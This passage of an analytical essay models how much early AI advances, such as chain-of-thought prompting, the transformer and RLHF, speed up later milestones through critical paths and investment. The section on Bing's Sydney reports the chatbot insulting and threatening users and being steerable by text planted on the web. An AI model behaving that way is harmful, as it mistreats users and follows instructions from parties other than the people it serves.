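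These figures apply only if researchers have time to try every pair. Weitzman's main point was that growth may eventually depend on how many ideas people can process rather than how many they can think of. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* explains that a society can at first investigate every possible new idea, so progress accelerates as ideas multiply. Later, research effort becomes the limit. Researchers then have more combinations than they can try, so an extra ingredient helps only if its combinations are better than those they would otherwise have tried. AI research is probably in this position, because laboratories have more ideas than they have the compute to test.

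Jones put Weitzman's combinations and Kortum's draws into one model. N ingredients make 2^N possible recipes, and people use the best recipe they have evaluated. Twenty ingredients make about a million recipes, and a twenty-first doubles that. The number of draws grows so fast that productivity can grow steadily even if recipe quality doesn't follow a Pareto distribution. A lucky recipe has no more lasting effect than in Kortum's model, but an extra ingredient has more, if the field would not soon have found it anyway.

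Jones and Kortum disagree about whether the number of valuable new ideas per year grows. In Kortum's model, it stays constant while research grows. In Jones's, each new idea is a smaller percentage improvement, so steady growth needs more of them every year. Kortum found no trend in domestic patents in the United States, France, Germany and Britain from 1952 to 1990. Jones, looking at later evidence as well, reports substantial increases in patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers. Patent counts are weak evidence for choosing between the models because the share of inventions that people patent may change, which Kortum himself thought needed more research.

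Jones also cites work by Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas, who found that the share of US patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from half in the 1800s to more than three quarters in recent decades. They also found that over 80 percent of all technologies ever developed are still used in new patents. This suggests that older ideas often stay in use after better ones arrive, although an old technology may survive in a form its inventor would hardly recognise.

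### How high the ceiling is

If methods can only get so good, an early idea can change when the field reaches the limit but not how high the limit is. Suppose AI software can become at most about 1,000 times as efficient as it is now, and efficiency doubles every year. The field reaches the limit in ten years. If an early idea is worth one doubling and later work builds on it, the field gets there in nine. Until then, the field is twice as efficient as it would have been without the idea, but after the tenth year there is no difference. The limit itself could change only if the early idea committed the field to a family of methods with a different limit.

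According to Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), better software could probably make compute about a trillion times (12 orders of magnitude) more effective. The estimate starts from the human brain, which performs about 10²⁴ calculations in a lifetime of learning. Forethought projected that training GPT-6, then unreleased, would take about 10²⁹ calculations. If a calculation is equally useful in both, GPT-6 would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than a brain.

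Forethought then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain. People spend only a small fraction of their time on focused study, and their learning material could be much better. Evolution is also a blind search that had to work within biological limits. This brings the total to 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

Hardly any of these steps is based on measurement. Forethought acknowledges that a calculation in GPT-6 might be worth much more or less than one in a brain. Its range for possible improvement on the brain spans a factor of a million. Forethought calls the work a rough research note, and adds that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before any physical limit. In an online discussion of its separate paper on a software intelligence explosion, a Forethought researcher agreed that the uncertainty about the limit was much wider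 than the range in that paper's model. The researcher thought that a week of reading and interviewing experts could improve the estimate substantially.

If the limit is twelve orders of magnitude away, the compute needed for a given capability can halve about 40 more times. If that compute falls 2.5-fold a year, reaching the limit would take 30 years. If every halving takes the same work and researchers can move freely between them, one halving that takes no work would bring the limit one fortieth sooner, or about nine months. At 60-fold a year, the field would reach the limit in under seven years, and the same halving would bring it two months sooner. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates of this rate by close to a factor of ten.

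Capability could keep rising after software reaches its limit. Forethought estimates that better chips could add about 6 orders of magnitude, and that building more chips could add about 5 more using energy captured on Earth. An early software idea wouldn't bring forward a milestone that needs both this hardware and the best possible software, unless better AI also sped up building the hardware.

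### Draws, steps and ingredients in AI

Some AI ideas look like draws from a fixed pool. An activation function, for example, is a simple formula that a neural network applies to the output of each unit. A layer normally uses only one, so a better formula replaces the old one. Many training settings are similar, since researchers try a range of values and keep the best.

Training a language model on a huge amount of text looks more like a step. The methods that turn such a model into an assistant or a reasoning model build on what it has already learned and would achieve little without it. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, shows how ideas work as ingredients, because it combines attention, residual connections and layer normalisation, which researchers had introduced earlier for other kinds of network.

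Better training data is harder to classify. Epoch AI thinks most software progress may come from it rather than from an accumulation of new algorithms. Removing duplicate text is like an item in the pool of ten, since a laboratory can do it thoroughly only once. But laboratories also use existing models to write and filter text for new ones, so a better model can lead to better data, which can lead to a still better model. If most gains are like removing duplicates, early ideas would carry over less than the smooth trend in efficiency suggests.

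Measuring how long the next improvement takes after an unexpectedly large advance can help tell these cases apart. In the search example, the lucky idea lengthens the expected wait from about one year to about two, because each draw becomes half as likely to be an improvement. On a ladder, the expected wait stays at a year. With recombination, it gets slightly shorter if researchers have time to try the new combinations. Waits vary so much by chance that telling one year from two would take roughly a dozen such advances. AI Impacts' preliminary finding that large advances left the percentage rate of progress unchanged fits a ladder better than a search.

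A laboratory can also run an ablation, which means retraining a later system without the early idea. If the idea was a draw that something better has replaced, there is nothing to remove. If it was a step, later methods should fail or help much less without it. If it was an ingredient, this system and others should lose some performance without it. But an ablation shows only what the later system depends on, not whether the field would have found a substitute by then.

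## Prerequisites and the critical path

Having an idea early may not make a later system that depends on it arrive sooner, because the system also needs other things that are not ready. Project schedulers face the same problem. In the late 1950s Morgan Walker of the chemical company DuPont and James Kelley of the computer maker Remington Rand developed the critical path method, which identifies the tasks that determine when a project finishes.

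### The longest chain

A project planner lists every task, how long it takes, and which tasks have to finish before it can start. The longest chain of dependent tasks, called the critical path, determines the earliest the project can finish. A delay to any task on this path delays the project. A task off the path has slack, meaning it can run late by some amount without delaying the project.

The method works for discoveries too if we treat ideas as tasks. Suppose milestone Z needs ideas X and Y, and work on both starts now. X takes 12 months, Y takes 18, and turning the two into Z takes another 6. That last step can't begin until month 18, so Z is due in month 24. Y is on the critical path. X has six months of slack, since it could arrive as late as month 18 without delaying Z.

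| Change | X arrives | Y arrives | Z arrives | Time gained at Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline path | month 12 | month 18 | month 24 | |
| X comes 6 months early | month 6 | month 18 | month 24 | 0 months |
| Y comes 4 months early | month 12 | month 14 | month 20 | 4 months |
| Y comes 8 months early | month 12 | month 10 | month 18 | 6 months |
| X comes 6 months early and Y 8 | month 6 | month 10 | month 16 | 8 months |

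Suppose a later advance needs both X and Y, and Y is due six months after X. Bringing X forward doesn't make the later advance arrive sooner, because Y is still missing, so the carry-over is 0. Bringing Y forward by four months makes the later advance arrive four months sooner, a carry-over of 1. Bringing Y forward by eight months makes it arrive only six months sooner, a carry-over of 0.75, because X is then the last to arrive.

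The last row differs from the growth equations, where the gains from separate advances add up. In that row, an early X alone gains nothing and an early Y alone gains six months, but together they gain eight. So the value of an early idea can depend on luck with other advances. An early X that looks wasted becomes worth two months if someone then finds Y much sooner than expected.

### When nobody knows how long each step will take

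Nobody can estimate how long a discovery will take the way a builder can estimate the time needed for a wall. In 1958 Charles Clark developed a version of the critical path method for the US Navy that allows for uncertain durations. The same idea gives a simple rule for early advances.

Suppose X arrives a short time d earlier than it otherwise would. If X would have been the last prerequisite to arrive, Z comes d earlier. If Y would have been the last, Z doesn't move. Averaging over the two cases gives

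expected gain ≈ d × P(X is on the critical path)

For example, suppose X and Y each have a constant discovery rate, as in the race model, with the same average waits as before, 12 and 18 months. The chance that Y comes first and X last is (1/18) / (1/12 + 1/18), or 40 percent. Getting X a month sooner therefore brings Z forward by about 12 days on average, and getting Y a month sooner brings it forward by about 18 days.

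The rule holds only when X arrives slightly earlier. A larger shift may put X ahead of Y, and after that, moving X even earlier doesn't help. The next table accounts for this.

| Change | Gain at Z, fixed durations | Average gain at Z, uncertain durations |
|---|---|---|
| X comes 6 months early | 0 months | 1.9 months |
| Y comes 4 months early | 4 months | 2.2 months |
| Y comes 8 months early | 6 months | 3.9 months |

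When the waits for X and Y are uncertain, X's carry-over rises from 0 to about 0.3 because X will sometimes be the bottleneck, and Y's falls for the same reason. Z also arrives later, in month 28.8 on average instead of month 24, because a long wait for either idea is enough to delay it.

The effect of an early advance depends heavily on which ideas have to wait for others. Suppose a milestone needs ten ideas that are equally hard to find. If people can look for all ten at the same time, each has a 10 percent chance of being found last, so finding one of them a month earlier brings the milestone forward by about three days on average. If people can only find them one after another, all ten are on the critical path, and finding any one of them a month earlier brings the milestone forward by a month.

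### When there is another way

So far Z has needed both ideas, but often a different idea could replace one of them. Suppose a third idea, W, could replace Y and is due in month 15. Z is then due in month 21, since nobody has to wait for Y. Moving Y four months earlier, to month 14, puts it only one month before W, so Z arrives one month earlier instead of four. Moving Y eight months earlier brings Z forward by three months instead of six, and moving Y earlier by three months or less doesn't change when Z arrives.

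An idea changes the milestone's date only if it comes before its substitutes and after everything else the milestone needs. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the gap Y fills will be the last to close, and Y is one of three equally promising ideas that could fill it. Y then has a 20 percent chance of deciding the date, so getting Y a month earlier brings the milestone forward by about six days on average.

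Many AI methods are partial substitutes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without common improvements and measured how much compute each one saved. If the savings were independent, all the improvements together would have cut the compute needed 21.7-fold, but they cut it 7.9-fold. That is about three halvings instead of 4.4, so overlap between the methods removed about a third of the expected halvings. Finding one of these methods early is therefore worth less in a field that already has the others or soon will.

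### Chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting means having a language model write out its intermediate steps before it answers. Hobbyists were using it before the laboratories published it. Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* dates it to July 2020, when players of the text adventure game AI Dungeon and other early users of OpenAI's model GPT-3 were experimenting with it. GPT-3 failed most simple multiplication problems when asked directly, but users could get the right answer by setting up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step. In an April 2026 article for *The Atlantic*, Alex Reisner credits the technique to gamers on the forum 4chan.

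Academic versions came later. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) mentions earlier work that had models write intermediate calculations on "scratchpads", mainly for computer programs. In the paper that made the technique famous, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (January 2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues gave Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM eight worked examples before each question. Its score on a set of mathematical word problems more than tripled from about 18 percent, setting a new record.

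The technique helped only large models. Gwern puts the threshold at about 80 billion parameters, and a post about the paper on Google's developer forum puts it at roughly 100 billion. Gwern's explanation is that errors compound across steps. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time solves a five-step problem 95 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 90 percent of the time solves it 59 percent of the time. By the same arithmetic, a model that gets half its steps right would succeed 3 percent of the time, so writing out the steps hardly helps a small model.

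Conjecture used this episode to argue that finding a capability early does harm. It wrote that the technique took "a few years" to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, and that this delay drastically slowed progress. The delay was shorter, about 18 months from the hobbyists' use of the technique to the paper. Andy Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, counts 19 months from the GPT-3 paper and concludes that a public model can be much more capable than anyone thought at its release.

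How much those 18 months mattered depends on the milestone. If the milestone is a model that can solve multi-step arithmetic problems when prompted well, Conjecture has a point. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was big enough, and users could already reach it. All that was missing was a way of phrasing the question, so the technique was on the critical path, and its slow spread probably delayed the milestone by close to the full 18 months. Some of the later gains would have had to wait for a larger model anyway, because GPT-3 was only a third of the size of PaLM. Laboratories without a model of GPT-3's size couldn't have used the technique at all, so for them it had slack.

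The claim looks much weaker for the products of the time. A commenter on Conjecture's post said that the technique became popular at about the time models became good enough to use it, and that laboratories had already discussed it many times. The commenter thought any delay would have had almost no effect on overall timelines, except through investment, and said that ChatGPT and the programming systems Codex and AlphaCode were not trained to reason this way. Conjecture answered that outsiders did not know what had gone into ChatGPT, and that better results would have brought in attention and money sooner.

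Of the milestones, the reasoning model came to depend most heavily on written reasoning, and o1-preview appeared 32 months after the chain-of-thought paper. If every laboratory had adopted the technique in July 2020, 18 months before the paper, an equal shift would have put o1-preview in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. But reasoning models also needed large-scale reinforcement learning and a strong model to start from, and it seems unlikely that OpenAI could have had all of this ready by then. Earlier experiments might have brought o1-preview forward by some of the 18 months, but probably not most of them.

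Lead times support the same conclusion. A laboratory can adopt a prompting trick in days, while a model with 100 billion parameters takes many months to plan, pay for and train. Steps that take that long are more likely to hold up later work. The exception is a period like the summer of 2020, when the large model had already been trained and only the prompting trick was missing.

### Ideas that need scale

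Chain-of-thought prompting is one of several ideas that helped only with enough compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods into compute-independent ones, which save a similar proportion of compute at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even hurt at small scales but help a lot at large ones. The paper measures a method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. A gain below 1 means the new method needs more compute than the old one for the same performance.

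Estimates based on published results put the gains at 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, which divides a network into many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each word. Both are classed as compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods have smaller gains of about 1.7 each. These include layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, and rotary embeddings, which tell the model where each word stands.

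They then trained small models of two sizes, with these results:

| Method | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention, where each word is compared with only some earlier words | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing some calculations | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |

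Sanderson and colleagues read this as support for their two categories, but the support is thin. The two model sizes are close together, and neither of the compute-dependent methods saved any compute at the larger one. They only stopped doing harm, which might also happen with a method that never becomes useful. The gains from the compute-independent methods shrank as the model grew, although the name suggests that they shouldn't depend on scale.

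Gundlach and colleagues tested the idea over a wider range. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) had estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023 (range 5 to 14 months), a 22,000-fold improvement in total. Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain that estimate, but most of the improvements they tested in small models saved less than half the compute, and the whole set together reduced it only 7.9-fold.

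Researchers compared the transformer with its predecessor, the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time, across a range of model sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating the two curves gives a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels and 352 at 2023 levels.

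They found a similar pattern for a change in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. A 2020 recipe put too little into text, and a 2022 recipe corrected this. The two recipes are about equally good at small sizes, but by 2023 the correction gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two scale-dependent changes and the smaller improvements together give a gain of about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

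The 352 is an extrapolation. The largest model trained had 29 million parameters, about 1/6,000 as many as GPT-3, and a small error in the slope of either curve would change the result a great deal. The experiments also didn't test changes to training data. Still, the advantage did grow within the range measured.

If they are right, compute was often the missing prerequisite. If someone had published the transformer in 2012 instead of 2017, it would have cut training compute perhaps several-fold at the sizes people could then afford. The 352-fold saving would still have had to wait for 2023's compute, and by 2023 the baseline path had the transformer as well. Most of the five-year head start would have been slack, unless the early result had persuaded someone to pay for bigger training runs sooner. Mixture of experts is a more extreme case. Sanderson and colleagues trace the idea to 1991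 but find its largest gains in models trained with more than 10²³ calculations. If someone had thought of it in 1986, it is hard to see which language model would have come earlier.

A shortage of compute can also delay the discovery itself. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a scale-dependent method may look unimpressive in a small test, or even worse than existing methods, so researchers can't recognise its value until they can run a large one. A laboratory that tried sparse attention only at 50 million parameters would have seen efficiency fall by half and moved on. Ideas like this probably can't have long head starts, because nobody has much reason to believe in them until the compute exists.

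Their results also make it harder to express the size of an idea in months of progress. A mixture-of-experts transformer looks about 63 percent more efficient than LSTMs every year as training runs grow, even if nobody discovers anything new, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. A smooth trend in algorithmic efficiency may therefore reflect bigger computers as much as a steady supply of new ideas. Saying that a method is worth nine months of progress assumes that new ideas arrive steadily.

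### Why the graph is hard to draw

Researchers can't list a milestone's prerequisites in advance, as a project planner lists tasks, because some of those prerequisites are ideas nobody has had yet. Even after reaching the milestone, they see only the route people took, and every step on it looks essential because nobody finished the alternatives.

The comparison with LSTMs has this problem because researchers largely stopped improving LSTMs once the transformer worked. The factor of 352 therefore compares a design that had years of tuning with one that most of the field had abandoned. Gundlach and colleagues say that better settings might narrow the gap. They cite the case of two standard training procedures for transformers, one of which was long thought much worse than the other until a 2025 study found that the right settings removed most of the difference. Without the transformer, people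 would presumably have put more work into LSTMs or found another design, so the real delay would have been shorter than the measured gap implies.

People can also move between steps, so finishing a step early can speed up later ones even when that step has slack. In the example of X, Y and Z, suppose that equally good teams work on X and Y, and that whichever finishes first joins the other. On the baseline path, the X team finishes in month 12 and joins the Y team, which cuts the remaining work on Y from six months to three. Z arrives in month 21. If X comes six months early, its team joins in month 6, Y is ready in month 12, and Z arrives in month 18. Z therefore arrives three months earlier, whereas with fixed teams an early X did not change when Z arrived.

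## Money and talent drawn in by an early advance

In the models so far, research effort either responded immediately to the field's knowledge or grew on its own schedule. An impressive result can also attract investors and recruits who would otherwise have come later or never. How far later milestones move depends partly on how many of them would have come anyway.

### Two stocks that feed each other

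A simple model has two quantities: the knowledge stock A, and a stock of resources K, meaning the money, people and machines at work on the field's problems. Resources produce knowledge, and better knowledge attracts resources:

dA/dt = K and dK/dt = A

If both start at 1 and time is in years, A and K stay equal and each grows 2.72-fold a year. The effect of a jump in either one follows from their sum, S = A + K, and their difference, D = A − K. Adding the two equations gives dS/dt = S, and subtracting them gives dD/dt = −D. The sum therefore grows 2.72-fold a year, while any gap between A and K shrinks by the same factor. In the long run, A approaches half of S.

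Suppose an early idea raises A by 10 percent and leaves K unchanged. This puts knowledge 35 days ahead of where it would have been. But S rises only 5 percent, from 2 to 2.1, which puts it 18 days ahead, so about half of the gain lasts. The other half fades because resources lag behind knowledge, as population does in the slower version of Kremer's model.

Suppose the idea raises A by only 1 percent, a head start of 3.6 days, but impresses investors so much that K rises by 10 percent. S then rises from 2 to 2.11, and distant milestones come about 20 days early, more than five times the head start.

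| Milestone due in | Days gained from 10% more knowledge | Days gained from 1% more knowledge and 10% more resources |
|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 25 | 13 |
| 1 year | 20 | 17 |
| 2 years | 18 | 19 |
| Far future | 18 | 20 |

A carry-over of five has a limit, though it may look like the compounding that Conjecture had in mind. Ten percent more resources put K 35 days ahead of the baseline path, while knowledge is 3.6 days ahead. Each stock speeds up only because the other is ahead, so the gain always settles between 3.6 and 35 days.

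The model also assumes that the baseline path never gets the same boost. If investors would have raised K by the same 10 percent six months later anyway, for example after a rival's announcement, the long-run gain from the extra money disappears. The gain from an idea disappears in the same way when a rival soon finds it too.

### Spending pulled forward and spending added

Investors who put money into a field after an advance may be spending it a little sooner than they otherwise would have, or spending money the field would never have received. Suppose a field spends at a rate of $100 billion a year, the rate doubles every two years for reasons unrelated to the advance, and progress depends only on the total spent so far. The table compares four ways investors might respond to an early advance.

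| Response | Days gained at a milestone due in 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors spend now $10 billion that they had planned for the second year | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Investors spend an extra $10 billion now and change nothing later | 26 | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Investors spend 10 percent more from now on | 28 | 49 | 82 | 97 |
| Spending doubles every 22 months instead of every 24 | 5 | 18 | 82 | 223 |

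Spending pulled forward speeds up only the milestones that come before the date when investors would have spent the money anyway. An extra $10 billion permanently reduces the work left to do, but the field later gets through that much work in a day. If spending stays 10 percent higher, the gain levels off at about 100 days, which is how long spending takes to grow by 10 percent. The whole spending schedule moves about 100 days earlier, so later milestones all end up shifted by about the same amount.

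Only faster growth in spending is a speedup, because it is the only response whose gain keeps increasing. It is also the hardest to notice early. It gains five days in the first year, the smallest one-year gain in the table, and after five years it has gained no more than a lasting 10 percent rise.

### The argument over RLHF and ChatGPT

The best-documented argument about money drawn in by an early advance concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training models on human ratings that Christiano worked on at OpenAI. OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT and released the chatbot on 30 November 2022. According to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023), some estimates gave ChatGPT 100 million users within two months. Microsoft, which had made a $10 billion deal with OpenAI, was building the technology into Office and Bing.

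In January 2023, Christiano defended his RLHF work by arguing that RLHF did not yet matter much to AI companies' income, because imitation learning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, worked nearly as well. The more useful RLHF became, the more certain it was that someone would develop it. He guessed that his work from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress in those years by a few tenths of a percent. Three tenths of a percent of three and a half years is about four days, which fits his estimate of a few days.

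He also thought that holding RLHF back would have gained little time, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then, once they realised their mistake, increased spending faster from a lower base. Much of the delayed investment would therefore have been made up.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He wrote that RLHF was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He said ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and he compared its effect to roughly $10 billion of additional investment in making AI more capable. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. He also doubted that others were about to do the same, since Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, was the only other laboratory focused on capabilities that had built the necessary system.

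Christiano replied that ChatGPT had its effect because it let anyone easily talk to a language model as an assistant, and people had not realised how good these models already were. He thought they would soon have found this out anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out, so it would be better to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

### From ten billion dollars to weeks

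Habryka then explained how he arrived at his $10 billion figure. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023, including internal spending by companies like Google and Microsoft, was between $200 billion and $500 billion. He thought this total might vary by about 50 percent depending on market conditions and on which products succeeded, and that products accounted for half of the variation. The variation due to products would then be $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20 percent of that.

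Christiano had objected that if every important event got this much credit, the effects would add up to far more than investment could plausibly vary. He later corrected part of this. The variances of independent causes add, and variance is the square of the typical deviation. If investment typically deviates from its average by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each contribute a typical deviation of $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

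Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was counting, he accepted that ChatGPT might have raised investment by 2 to 5 percent. He guessed that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

The spending model above gives a rough check on Christiano's guess. Spending 2 to 5 percent more in a single year brings a milestone five years away forward by about two to four days, which fits his figure. A permanent rise of 2 to 5 percent brings it forward by 17 to 42 days, which is more than he allowed, or by 12 to 30 days if researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so that λ is 0.5. Christiano had said his guess depended on such diminishing returns, on how fast investment was already growing and on how much trained people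 mattered.

Habryka thought the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by 8 to 16 weeks. He argued that a good part of the new money would go directly into building AGI, and guessed that this made each dollar three to five times as effective as the average dollar of AI investment, though he was very unsure of the multiplier. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate came from expecting the first investments to attract more, and from a small chance that the race between companies would matter enormously. He raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after reading that it had reached 100 million users faster than any earlier consumer application.

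Another commenter thought Habryka's total for investment was much too high, and guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion in 2023. If ChatGPT brought in $10 billion, a smaller total would make its share larger, perhaps 20 percent instead of 2 to 5 percent. But Habryka had calculated the $10 billion as a share of his total, so that figure would presumably shrink too. Nobody in the discussion had measured investment, so the final estimates in weeks are also guesses.

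### Whether something else could have replaced RLHF

Both sides used two earlier OpenAI models as evidence. OpenAI tuned text-davinci-002 by training it to imitate the answers that reviewers rated highest. It tuned the successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF and released it a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano said that direct comparisons showed a real but modest improvement. One user remembered text-davinci-002 as unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT as clearly better from the first day.

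The comparison is weaker evidence for either side than it looks. OpenAI may have changed the training data between the two models as well as the method. Both methods also use human ratings, so comparing them does not show how a chatbot would have done without them. Average scores on ordinary tasks are a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people try to make it misbehave, which is what a large company worries about most.

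A chatbot that Microsoft released in Bing in February 2023 looked like a better test. The chatbot, codenamed Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, Gwern suggested that Sydney was a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly tuned on sample dialogues, without RLHF. Gwern later added that this had been confirmed. Habryka argued that Sydney therefore showed what the best alternative to RLHF could do, and that it was not good enough to sell. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix it using only more imitation learning, it would still fail much worse than ChatGPT.

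Others replied that Microsoft had tuned Sydney badly. Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, even though neither used RLHF in the narrow sense. Sydney also read live search results, so users could influence it by planting text on the web. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the chatbot's inaccurate or bizarre answers, and that Microsoft apparently released it anyway. If so, Microsoft may not have tried very hard to tune it.

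Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations, and some months later Digital Trends found the chatbot much improved. The limit is one of the cruder repairs that Christiano expected companies to use, though it also made the product less useful. The improvement alone doesn't settle Habryka's bet, which depends on whether RLHF caused it.

In the May 2024 podcast episode *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, whether anybody could have made it by fine-tuning OpenAI's models themselves. Schulman thought that one round of training on answers written by people would not have been enough. He thought that several rounds, in which people corrected the model's own answers and trained it on the corrections, could have come "pretty close", though this would have taken real work.

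Schulman also said that the first tuned versions of GPT-4, which used OpenAI's full reinforcement-learning methods, sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs". So Sydney's behaviour may have come partly from the model being new, powerful and only briefly tuned, whatever the method. OpenAI improved its own models by mixing conversations into the instruction data, because raters had a clearer idea of how a helpful assistant should behave than of how to complete a text helpfully.

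This evidence supports Christiano on the main point, that a slightly worse substitute was within reach. It also partly supports Habryka, because the substitute Schulman described needs repeated human correction and, in Schulman's words, looks "a bit more like RL". A laboratory that had never worked with human feedback would have needed some time to develop it. Christiano thought the best argument that his work hadn't mattered was that much of what followed RLHF worked poorly on models of GPT-3's size and better on larger ones. Some of the early work could therefore have waited for the larger models without delaying later advances.

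### What the release itself brought forward

A chatbot could have arrived early even if RLHF did not, because several teams were already building one. Schulman said that Google's chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, were good at conversation but more suited to playing a character than to practical work. Microsoft had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, according to a spokesperson quoted in Fortune (2023). On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's release, a user there complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot, Sydney, had called him "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not verify the exchange, but if it is real, the public was using a Microsoft chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it drew little outside attention.

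Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that the model behind ChatGPT had been available to developers for about ten months before the release, and that he had expected one of them to build a chatbot with it. But for a long time OpenAI's own rules had forbidden most of the interesting uses of chatbots.

OpenAI nearly did not release ChatGPT. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), drawing on a Forbes article, recounts that the company shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022 to work on more specialised products. It changed course in November, after those products failed to catch on internally and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had drawn great interest. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, recalled that nobody at the company was very taken with the chatbot. The journalist Kevin Roose (2023), in *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, reports that staff got two weeks'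 notice to release it, and that some were confused because OpenAI had spent the year preparing GPT-4.

The date of ChatGPT's release was therefore partly a matter of chance, as Habryka's view of history would suggest. But Schulman said that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have come out then even without ChatGPT, and made the same impression, ChatGPT brought in the money and attention at most about 15 weeks early.

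In another online discussion, one participant argued that releasing a product several months early brings advanced AI forward by at least as long, because investment, talent and demand for chips build on each other. The second participant thought this was a big leap. If investors respond to what AI can visibly do, ChatGPT's release date hardly matters once GPT-4 is out, but if investment takes time to build after excitement begins, earlier excitement brings earlier investment. The second participant thought the truth was probably somewhere in between, and added that companies like Google could already afford to work at nearly full speed during those months. Governments had also started paying attention sooner, they said, which might slow AI down.

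The two-stock model gives a rough estimate of the gain in both cases. If investors respond only to what AI can do, resources return to their baseline path after GPT-4's release, and the long-run gain is close to zero. If investment instead follows a schedule that starts when the excitement does, resources run 15 weeks ahead, but knowledge does not, because OpenAI had the AI model either way. The gain then settles at about eight weeks.

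With a head start of 15 weeks, Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks implies a carry-over of roughly 0.07 to 0.27, and Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks implies roughly 0.5 to 1.1. The lower estimate seems more likely, given how close GPT-4 was. For the effect to exceed 15 weeks, ChatGPT would have to have changed how fast spending grew afterwards, for example by starting a race that GPT-4 alone would not have started. That is possible, but years of fast growth in spending would not show that it did, because GPT-4 would have come out anyway and Google and Microsoft would have reacted to it.

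ChatGPT's later success is also inconclusive evidence. ChatGPT had 800 million users by November 2025, but that number reflects three years of better models, most of which OpenAI would presumably have built anyway.

### How quickly a field can use new money

All of these estimates assume that money turns into research as soon as it arrives. The commenter who doubted Habryka's total tested this by asking what a company could do with $50 billion in one year. At an average salary of $300,000, with two dollars of equipment for each dollar of pay, the money would support about 55,000 people, whereas the large technology companies each employed 100,000 to 200,000 people for all their work. At the same rates, $10 billion would support about 11,000 people, probably far more than had ever helped to train a large language model.

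If the supply of trained people and chips is fixed for a while, extra money mainly raises salaries and prices. Suppose two thirds of an extra $10 billion goes to equipment that won't arrive for two years, because factories are fully booked and new data centres still need buildings and electricity. Suppose also half of the rest goes to higher pay for people already in the field. Only $1.7 billion then buys additional work in the first year. In the spending example above, the gain at a milestone one year away falls from 26 days to about four.

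Shortages reduce the gain much less for distant milestones. If the equipment arrives after two years at the expected price, the gain at a milestone five years away is about five days, compared with six if the field could have used all the money immediately. Shortages therefore delay the effect of new money more than they cancel it, unless chip makers keep the extra money as profit.

Unlike a single payment, a trained person who moves into a field in 2023 may still be working there ten years later. Christiano suggested that new people entering AI might matter more than the few weeks themselves, and Habryka was most worried about the number of companies competing. If the newcomers would otherwise have joined a year later, after GPT-4 or some other success, each adds an extra year of work. If they would never have joined, they raise research effort for as long as they stay. They raise the growth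 rate of that effort only if they in turn bring in more people than would otherwise have come.

### Companies founded early

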